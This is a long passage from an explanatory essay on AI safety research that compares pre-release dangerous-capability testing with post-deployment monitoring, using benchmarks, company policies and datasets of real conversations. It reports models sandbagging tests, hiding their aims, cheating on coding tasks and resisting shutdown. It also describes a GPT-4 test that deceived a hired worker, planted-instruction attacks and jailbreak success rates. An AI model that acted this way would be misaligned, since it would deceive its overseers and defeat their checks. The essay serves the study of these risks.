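The first monitor scores much higher on the balanced benchmark, but a company with two reviewers would probably prefer the second, which finds 7 of the 10 harmful transcripts for a hundredth of the review work. Accuracy on the real transcripts is no better a guide, because it ranks the useless monitor first. The best monitor depends on how rare the harm is, how bad a missed case would be, and how many alarms people have time to read, so no single accuracy figure can identify it.

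Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids part of this problem. Yang and colleagues give a miss rate, the share of harmful samples the monitor fails to flag, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless samples it flags. A company can then combine these rates with its own estimate of how common the harm is. It can also pass the first monitor's alarms to a second, slower one. If the second also catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. But two monitors built on similar models would probably share some mistakes, which would leave more false alarms.

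Benchmarks are also usually too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,505 harmless samples. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 2,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

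A company with real users can easily collect that many transcripts, and it can count false alarms by reading only the ones its monitor flags. It can't count misses this way, because they are among the transcripts nobody read. A benchmark is better for estimating misses, since its designers know which samples are harmful. The most informative research on monitors would therefore use both real transcripts and benchmarks, but academics can usually use only benchmarks.

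These difficulties make it hard to build a good benchmark for monitors, but they don't explain why researchers built so few bad ones. A balanced set of labelled transcripts is fairly simple to assemble and produces a clear ranking. If researchers mainly wanted something they could score and publish, they could have used such sets and ignored the problem of rarity. The difficulties explain the lack of benchmarks only if researchers were deterred by doubts about what a score meant, and the history of other benchmarks suggests that they often weren't.

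### Scores that measured something else

Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks researchers treated as measures of general ability, particularly ImageNet and GLUE, lack construct validity, meaning that they don't adequately represent what people use them to measure. ImageNet's creators wanted it to cover the whole world of objects, but its photographs usually have the object in the middle, unlike most of what a camera records. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

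GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. Raji and colleagues found that the designers narrowed these down mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing and whether existing programs still had room to improve. The chosen tasks hardly covered some basic parts of understanding language, such as handling negation or working out what a speaker means in context, so a model could do well on all of them and still misunderstand people.

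Averaging scores also hides problems. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. An average over both tasks doesn't show whether either program is safe to use, and it can obscure poor results for a minority of the people a system will serve. Companies still cited scores as evidence of how their products would perform, and Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

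Most of the alternatives that Raji and colleagues recommend don't require users, even though monitoring is the obvious way to learn how a system performs in use. They propose adversarial testing, error analysis, audits, measurements of energy use, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They also want narrower benchmarks for well-defined tasks. Researchers could therefore reject the dominant benchmarks and still do nearly all their work before release.

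Safety benchmarks had problems too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better score on a safety benchmark usually meant a safer model or merely a more capable one. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and combined them into one capability score per model, choosing the weights that made the models' scores differ most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They then compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders were identical, and −100% means they were reversed.

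These are some of the results, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
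| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could improve its scores on these by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. These benchmarks still have some value, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, but the models would probably have improved in this respect without any safety research. The results come from models released by 2024, and some of the correlations may have changed since developers began training against problems such as sycophancy.

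The choice of metric could decide the result. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is an example. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure, while another is right 70% of the time and says so. In the simplest version of the measure, their scores are:

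- Overconfident model: 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.99² ≈ 0.05
- Perfectly calibrated model: 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21

The overconfident model scores much better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, whereas a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%.

So researchers often used tests that didn't measure what they wanted to know. This supports the claim that convenient scores attract research, and it means that researchers learned less about safety from testing papers than the large number of those papers suggests. But it weakens the claim that monitoring was neglected because good scores were hard to devise. Something else must have made even a poor benchmark for monitors harder to produce or less attractive to use. One possible reason is that researchers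 lacked access to real transcripts. Another is that no funder asked for such a benchmark.

### When monitoring had benchmarks

Researchers could score some parts of monitoring, including anomaly detection and calibration, years ago. If a convenient score were enough to attract research, work on these problems should have flourished. Perhaps some of it did but was not counted as safety research, since many such papers would fall under reliability, which Silva kept separate from safety.

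It is debatable how well developed these benchmarks were. Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection out of their study because they thought it had no well-established benchmarks, though they also mention common rules for comparing methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. A researcher could therefore score a detector but may not have had a famous leaderboard on which to win attention, which is a smaller barrier than having no way to measure progress.

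Ren and colleagues excluded transparency research for the same reason. It overlaps heavily with interpretability, which by 2022 was one of three areas of AI safety that researchers at CSET chose to map. Research on the inner workings of models thus became prominent without the kind of benchmark that monitoring supposedly needed. But interpretability researchers could download an open model and start work right away, an advantage most monitoring researchers lacked.

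Benchmarks for monitors of language models are recent. Yang and colleagues describe theirs, published in January 2026, as the first to test systematically how reliably language models detect misbehaviour by other models. It pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 acceptable responses to the same tasks. Some of the misbehaviour is blatant, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. In other examples, a model gives in to a misleading hint. To make sure the hint was responsible, the team kept only cases where the model had answered correctly without it. For examples of a model exploiting loopholes in its task, two experts had to agree that it had done so.

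They tested 22 language models as monitors. Open models missed more misbehaviour than commercial ones, and most monitors that missed less also raised more false alarms. The team then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples. It got better at spotting the kinds of misbehaviour it had trained on, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to new kinds. This is good evidence that changing inputs are an obstacle, since a monitor will be used on misbehaviour that wasn't in its training data.

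However, the benchmark is probably easier than real monitoring in at least one respect. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks for which they could produce one clearly good and one clearly bad response. Reliable labels required this, but it removed many of the ambiguous cases that a company's reviewers would have to settle.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) tests monitors on records of everything an agent did during a task. The records are synthetic, so no real user produced them. Monitors told to look at the agent's actions could distinguish harmful records from harmless ones, both when a user had split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and when an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. But they also flagged records in which the agent had refused to do anything wrong. When the harm was split into steps, they raised their first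 alarm during the harmful part of the record in only 33–50% of harmful cases. A benchmark that measured only whether the monitor flagged the record would count the other alarms as successes, even if they came too late to stop anything.

Research on a problem can begin before there is a benchmark for it. People were already using language models as monitors, and doubting their reliability, before this benchmark existed. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues had a language model read coding agents' reasoning to catch them cheating. The benchmark may attract more researchers to the problem, but it can't have caused the interest that led to it.

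### How much benchmarks explain

The history of the common task method suggests that whether people can score a problem depends partly on whether somebody pays to make it possible. DARPA wanted progress in speech recognition, so it chose the tasks and paid for contests with hidden test sets and an impartial referee. Netflix built its contest from customer records, so private data was not an absolute barrier. A government or a company could have sponsored a similar contest for monitors, using real transcripts with personal details removed, although protecting users' privacy would have been harder with conversations than with film ratings. The lack of benchmarks therefore results partly from the low priority that funders gave to monitoring, and it may also have contributed to the low volume of research.

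Silva's figures give a rough idea of how much conference culture mattered. AI ethics researchers used evidence from deployed systems about six times as often as safety researchers, even though they submitted papers to the same conferences and faced similar pressure to produce comparable scores. Benchmark culture could explain why such evidence was rare in both fields, but it can't easily explain the difference between them. That difference probably has more to do with the harms each group worried about. Ethics researchers often studied harms that were already happening to people, while safety researchers were often concerned with systems that did not exist yet.

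Benchmarks best explain the neglect of research on AI's effects on people, where the evidence of neglect is also strongest. These effects take months to appear, differ between users and have no agreed right answer, so they are hard to score with a benchmark. Misuse is easier to score because researchers can write and label examples of it. Drift is easier still in a business like lending, where lenders eventually find out which loans were repaid, and the paper counts don't establish that researchers neglected it. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if benchmarks steered research, and the argument about sudden catastrophe gives no reason to expect it.

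Benchmarks explain much less of what happened inside AI companies. Koch and Peterson note that leading corporate laboratories such as OpenAI only occasionally submit papers for publication, so their staff have less need to please conference reviewers. These companies also have the transcripts that academics lack. If they still put more work into testing than monitoring, it was more likely because they needed test results to decide whether to release a model.

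## Dangerous-capability testing as a condition of release

Since 2023 several leading AI companies have promised to base decisions about releasing new models partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could enable severe harm. A company needs the results by its planned release date, so testing had an immediate use that monitoring lacked. This explains much more about the priorities of AI companies and the outside groups that test their models than about academic research, since Silva found only 11 papers on such tests at the main conferences.

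### The case for testing first

The argument has four steps:

1. A model can contribute to a severe harm only if it has certain abilities.
2. Testers who try hard enough can find out whether it has them.
3. Outsiders gain access to those abilities when the developer releases the model.
4. The developer should therefore test for them before release, and release a model that has them only with adequate safeguards.

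Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues set out much of this reasoning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. Even well-funded terrorist groups that want to cause such harm often fail, so a model that can't make them much more capable probably adds little to the danger. The paper lists nine kinds of ability that might add more, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems.

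Many harms don't require a dangerous capability. A companion app can make its users lonelier without being unusually capable, and a medical program can hurt patients because it works badly. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out harms from incompetence and harms that depend mostly on wider social forces. Dangerous-capability testing was therefore never meant to cover most of AI's effects on people, the area that safety researchers have most clearly neglected.

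Testers may also be unable to find every dangerous ability. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. An early test would have underestimated what its users could eventually do with it. Abilities can be dangerous in combination, and a user can supply one that the model lacks.

A developer that tests a model before release still has reason to monitor it afterward. Whether its safeguards are adequate depends on how well they resist people who haven't yet tried to break them, and the developer can only estimate that beforehand.

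### How a test works

Testers begin with a threat model. One that received early attention involved an AI model that could, on its own, earn or steal money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and keep running when people try to shut it down.

Letting a model attempt this for real would be dangerous, so testers use proxy tasks, smaller exercises that stand in for parts of the plan. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The work was done at the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, ARC Evals, now called METR. Anthropic (2023) adopted a similar test in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on catastrophic risk. The test's tasks assumed that no human would intervene to stop the model,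 so a model that passed might still fail against real opposition. Testers might also overlook a route by which a model that failed the tasks could succeed.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Testers can improve their prompts, add software that lets the model use tools, or fine-tune it by training it further for a particular purpose. *ARC Evals new report*, the Alignment Forum summary of the study, concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. But better prompts and software made a significant difference, and a company that fine-tuned a model for unrelated reasons could also make it better at these tasks. A test result can therefore go out of date even if no one trains the model for anything dangerous.

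Anthropic limited how much effort testers had to put into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could reach the threshold with extra work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be up to $1 million of extra work, which a criminal group might be able to afford if it stole the model.

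Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by making too few attempts. Suppose a model can produce a working attack on some program in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has about a two in three chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 500 times has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of failing every time. If the attacker can easily check whether an attack works, a low success rate offers little protection.

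The testers then compare the result with a threshold. Anthropic set the threshold for self-replication at a 50% success rate across its list of tasks. For weapons, it asked whether the model substantially increased the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this comparison because otherwise each company could justify a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors.

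It's much easier to measure whether a model passes 50% of a set of tasks than to know whether 50% is dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had first considered didn't require stricter safeguards after all, and made this threshold a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing.

Lastly, somebody has to decide what to do about the test results. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic assigned models to AI safety levels, loosely based on the American system for handling dangerous biological materials. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger protection against theft and stronger safeguards against misuse. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it promised to pause training or delay release.

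### Why testers measured ability

Measuring ability seemed to avoid the problem of hidden aims. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned, so testers don't need to know its aims. A model that patiently hid its aims, as Bostrom feared, could pass every test of good behaviour, but the deception wouldn't matter much if the model couldn't do anything dangerous.

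Testing a model's aims directly is harder than testing its abilities. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model may say it doesn't object to being shut down, but this doesn't reveal what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Testers would have to observe it in a wide range of situations, including some that nobody can simulate. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment tests to be the most difficult to build, which gave researchers a practical reason to test abilities first.

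But this approach works only if the model tries its best. A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because a model can easily fail on purpose but can't easily fake a successful attack on a well-protected computer. A company that wants to release a model without special safeguards relies on the weaker evidence, a test that found no dangerous ability. If the model underperforms on purpose, testers again need to know its aims. Shevlane and colleagues recognised the general problem of models deliberately appearing safe. They wanted tests that could eventually rule this out, and warned against relying on behaviour alone.

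Fine-tuning may help, because rewarding a model for succeeding at a task should make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose, at least when testers can recognise success. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, so that the results would reflect the worst case it knew of.

Testers can also look for the abilities a model would need to fail a test deliberately. It would have to recognise the test (evaluation awareness) and understand why a low score would help it. Shevlane and colleagues listed deception and a model's awareness of its own situation among dangerous abilities. If a model clearly lacks these abilities, its low scores on other tests are more trustworthy. But a model that has them could also hide them, so testers would need to detect them while they were still developing.

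Developers also have reason to compare test results with data from real use. If a model fails hacking tests but later does equally difficult hacking for a customer, its developer learns that the tests underestimated it. The comparison would not expose a model that held back in both settings.

### How testing became part of the release decision

GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs of text, was an early example of a language model that a company withheld because of what people might do with it. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

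*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from one with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full version with about 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI did its own research and worked with four outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily people fell for disinformation written by the model, and a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it.

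As part of this process, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no clear evidence that anyone was doing so, and the people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. These findings were one of its reasons for releasing the larger versions. But OpenAI was monitoring public discussion rather than use of the model, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other skilled groups were much harder to observe.

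When OpenAI withheld the model, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. A test with a stated threshold would have answered this objection better than a general concern about misuse, because it would have given outsiders something specific to dispute. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, later described staged release as partly a way to allow time for testing. It recommended that independent auditors examine models during this period, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access so that auditors would not fear losing it for reporting unflattering results.

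By 2023, companies were inviting outsiders to test their models for specific dangerous abilities. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether they could spread by themselves. It published more information that March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). In one exercise, the testers used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Others tested whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals.

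Shevlane and colleagues turned this kind of work into a general plan that May. The co-authors included staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that would have to carry out the plan. Anthropic published its policy in September and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI's policy covered four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The company rated the risk in each from low to critical, and promised to release a model only if every risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

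Paul Christiano co-authored both the ARC Evals study and the plan by Shevlane and colleagues, and Anthropic designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that he and ARC Evals were developing. He thought people could learn from early failures, so his involvement makes it less likely that the focus on testing came from a belief that detection after release would always be too late.

Governments added to the demand for tests. In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described its new framework and a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain level of ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

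### What the plans asked of monitoring

All of the 2023 plans expected safety work to continue after a model passed its tests. Shevlane and colleagues thought nobody could fully anticipate how a model would behave in a complex environment, where users might find new applications or new ways of prompting it. They wanted developers to monitor a newly released model's inputs and outputs, collect incident reports, and design new tests based on what they found. Their ideal was "continuous deployment review", in which a developer keeps reassessing a model in use and can restrict or withdraw it at any time.

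Anthropic already used a classifier to look for harmful requests and answers. For more dangerous models, it planned stronger automatic detection and a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it would track observed misuse and use what it learned to update its risk ratings and identify dangers it hadn't thought of. However, OpenAI often used "monitoring" to mean tracking a model's risk over time, which it could do by repeating tests without observing users.

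The plans gave testing a more definite role than monitoring. OpenAI defined each level of risk by what a model could do, not by what people had done with it. A high enough score could block a release, while evidence from use was one of several things that might inform a rating. A company could therefore release a model more easily with unfinished monitoring than with unfinished tests. Shevlane and colleagues ended with four recommendations for developers and four for governments. They did not mention monitoring models in use in any of the eight, although they also urged governments to build up the whole process they had described, which included such monitoring.

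This imbalance arose partly because their paper was about evaluation. But later work on safety cases had a similar focus. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries develop them from the start of a system's design until its retirement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, even when their authors also call for monitoring afterwards. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests.

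### How the policies had changed by 2026

OpenAI began to treat some models as dangerous before release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with a "High" capability. For a "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that one report assesses what a model can do and another assesses its safeguards. An internal group reviews both and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model.

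OpenAI first applied the Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the rating for hacking. Testers then had to show that the model was safe enough for a lower rating. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Besides the benchmarks, it cited an assessment in which experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into attacks that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a file, and that could give an ordinary user full control of the system.

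The meaning of the rating had changed somewhat since 2023. One of the original conditions for Critical was that a model could find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. By 2026 the condition referred to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording was more practical, because no set of tests could have covered all software, but it also made the condition easier to meet. The alternative condition, that a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal, hardly changed.

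OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient, even though testing had not shown the model to be harmless. In tests of prompts designed to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in 12 requests, so OpenAI also relied on monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can therefore become a condition of release once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. This may be one reason companies put more work into monitoring as their models became more capable.

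Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It acknowledged that it couldn't specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a general expectation that developers make a strong argument for safety. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release, covering all its public models and any internal ones that posed significant additional risks.

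One of Anthropic's new thresholds applies when an AI system has some capacity for independent action and deception, and people also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive resources. A test could measure the system's capacity for deception, but Anthropic would have to look at how its own staff used the system to know how much they relied on it. For AI that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic planned to monitor internal agents by logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems.

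The new policy also weakened the link between test results and the decision to stop. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Now it promised to delay a highly capable model only in cases such as when it had a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them had strong safety measures. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but the change means that a worrying test result may no longer be enough to prevent a release. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February.

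### Harm before release

In January 2025 METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company has access to it, and that some earlier safety work, including its own, had focused too heavily on testing before public release. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, METR argued, because the main risk is to the people who buy them. It would also make sense for AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

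A test just before public release would come too late to prevent some harms. Before then, somebody might steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Employees might misuse the model for ideological reasons or personal gain. A misaligned agent might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society expects strict security long before anyone uses the product.

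METR objected partly to when companies tested. It recommended that they test models earlier, at least before their staff use them widely, and try to forecast what future models will be able to do. It also wanted better security, more openness about unreleased models, and better monitoring of internal use. It did not want companies to stop testing before deployment, which it accepted was probably necessary for developing powerful AI responsibly, but it emphasised the other measures because it thought they were much more neglected.

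METR's criticism applied less well to some earlier plans than to others. In 2023 Anthropic had distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of having one, such as its theft or its escape during internal use. It promised to test models during training and to strengthen security before training more dangerous ones. Shevlane and colleagues had also suggested testing models before developers used them internally to write code. Early advocates of testing had thus seen much of the problem, but their answer relied heavily on more tests.

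Events supported METR's concern that models could cause harm before release. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread might end with the model spreading. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a hacking test, so testing the agents later, before public release, could not have prevented it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the incident and Astra's early results had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. By then, OpenAI was calling for much of what METR had recommended 19 months earlier.

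### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for testing before release is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can restrict it or switch it off when monitoring reveals a problem. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can't stop misuse even if it detects it immediately, so testing before release is its last chance to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. METR made a similar point about theft, noting that withdrawing a model from public access stops customers from misusing it but doesn't remove the danger from weights that somebody has already stolen.

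The tests also have to be more demanding for open models. Users can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, so the developer needs to know what it could do without them. If someone later finds a better way to prompt the model, as happened with GPT-3, the developer can't withdraw it. A result just below a threshold should therefore be less reassuring for an open model than for one the developer can withdraw.

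Staged release lets a developer combine testing with some monitoring before publishing the weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first let people use the model on computers it controlled and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after that first release, but thorough research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years. A developer that wants to learn from early use therefore has to protect the weights for at least as long as that research takes.

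Companies that keep their weights private can withdraw a model at any time, which makes monitoring more useful to them than to developers of open models. The reasons above don't explain why these companies would give monitoring a low priority. They still have a reason to test first, because closing a user's account doesn't erase dangerous instructions the user has already copied.

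## Who holds the data on how models are used

A company that runs an AI model can study the records of what people do with it, but most outside researchers can't. University researchers may have concentrated on testing because they had no other way to study the models, but the companies had plenty of deployment data and still published little research on it.

### What a monitoring study needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop treats some customers unfairly. The conversations alone won't tell her, because the agent might promise a refund and never issue it. She needs five kinds of record, and no single organisation is likely to hold them all:

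| Record | What she could learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | What customers asked for and what the agent told them | The company that runs the app, and the host that runs the model |
| Action logs | Whether the agent issued the refund | The company that runs the app |
| Model version | Whether a change in behaviour followed an update | The developer and the host |
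| User context | Who the customers are and what they were trying to do | The customers, and partly the company that runs the app |
| Outcomes | Whether anyone lost money or gave up on a valid claim | The customers, and sometimes nobody |

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that who holds the data depends on how the model reaches its users. OpenAI develops and hosts its own models and runs ChatGPT, so it has most of the first three kinds of record for that chatbot. The language-learning company Duolingo built an app on GPT-4. Messages from the app's users reach both Duolingo and the model's host, but Duolingo and its users may expect the host not to look at them. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the records are scattered among thousands of machines.

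A developer may not know what safeguards its business customers use. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model may lack many of ChatGPT's protections when another company builds it into a product, and that hardly anyone has published research on how well those companies replace them. So even a developer willing to share everything could supply only part of the data needed for the refund study.

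### What 10,000 passed tests leave open

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 prompts and it fails on none of them. Assume that the prompts are independent and representative of real use, and that the model fails on each with probability *p*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If people use the model 100 million times a day, this bound allows anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the testers would need about three million prompts without a failure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If each message counts as a use, there could be nearly 800,000 failures a day despite the same perfect score.

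Both assumptions are optimistic. If the testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each 100 times, and the model treats every version of a question alike, they effectively have 100 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. They also can't choose a representative sample of prompts without knowing what people ask. A good pre-deployment evaluation may therefore depend on deployment data from an earlier model.

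Testing is still more efficient for a danger that somebody has thought of. Ten thousand prompts about making a pathogen will reveal more about that risk than 10,000 ordinary conversations, few of which would mention pathogens. Deployment data are most valuable for finding failures that nobody anticipated and for measuring how common a known failure is. Even then, somebody has to recognise the failure, which can be hard because the logs would look ordinary if a model gave 30,000 people a day a slightly wrong dose for a medicine and they all believed it.

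### The conversations outsiders could read

Much of outsiders' work on real use has relied on two public collections of about a million conversations each. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered one of them, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, between April and August 2023 through a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare them. The conversations came from 210,479 internet addresses, which give a rough count of users. Nearly half were with one open model, Vicuna-13B, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4.

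Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and some of the prompts may have come from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users tend to start with hostile or explicit prompts. Many of the conversations are closer to evaluation than to monitoring, because the visitor wanted to see what the model would do and did not plan to rely on the answer.

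*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) came closer to capturing ordinary use. The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed twice to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Users didn't need an account, which probably attracted people who wanted things they would not request under their own names. At least one of two automatic classifiers marked 10.46% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The researchers also expected the data to overrepresent people who work in computing and members of the Reddit forums where others had shared the link.

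Even this skewed sample contained things that a laboratory test would have missed. Zhao and colleagues found that many users had copied jailbreaks from the internet word for word. One of these prompts, used by 531 people, worked about 16% of the time, while a less popular one worked 71% of the time. Because each conversation was dated, they could also see that the share of toxic answers fell sharply after June 2023, which they attributed mainly to OpenAI's update to its models that month.

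But these collections age quickly. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (March 2026) had to look for failures in WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that were long out of date by then. A larger edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024 because later traffic has huge, irregular spikes. Collecting new conversations is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues had to suspend their GPT-4 service for several months in 2023 when it strained their budget, and Zheng and colleagues were looking for sponsors to fund quarterly releases of new data.

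Neither collection includes logs of agents working on other people's computers, or any record of what users did after the conversation. To study harm in the outside world, researchers have mostly used incident databases, which civil-society groups compile from news reports and other public sources. Stein and colleagues credit these databases with helping researchers classify and quantify harms. But the databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and made public, and they don't record how much people used each system. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. If the number of reports doubles, the cause might be a worse model, more users or more attention from journalists.

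### What the companies published

Companies have published summaries of far larger and more recent collections of conversations than outsiders can obtain. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without staff reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts and removes descriptions that still contain private information.

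The team tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found misuse that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. Each request was allowed, but together they were a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's other monitors, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. The monitors had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

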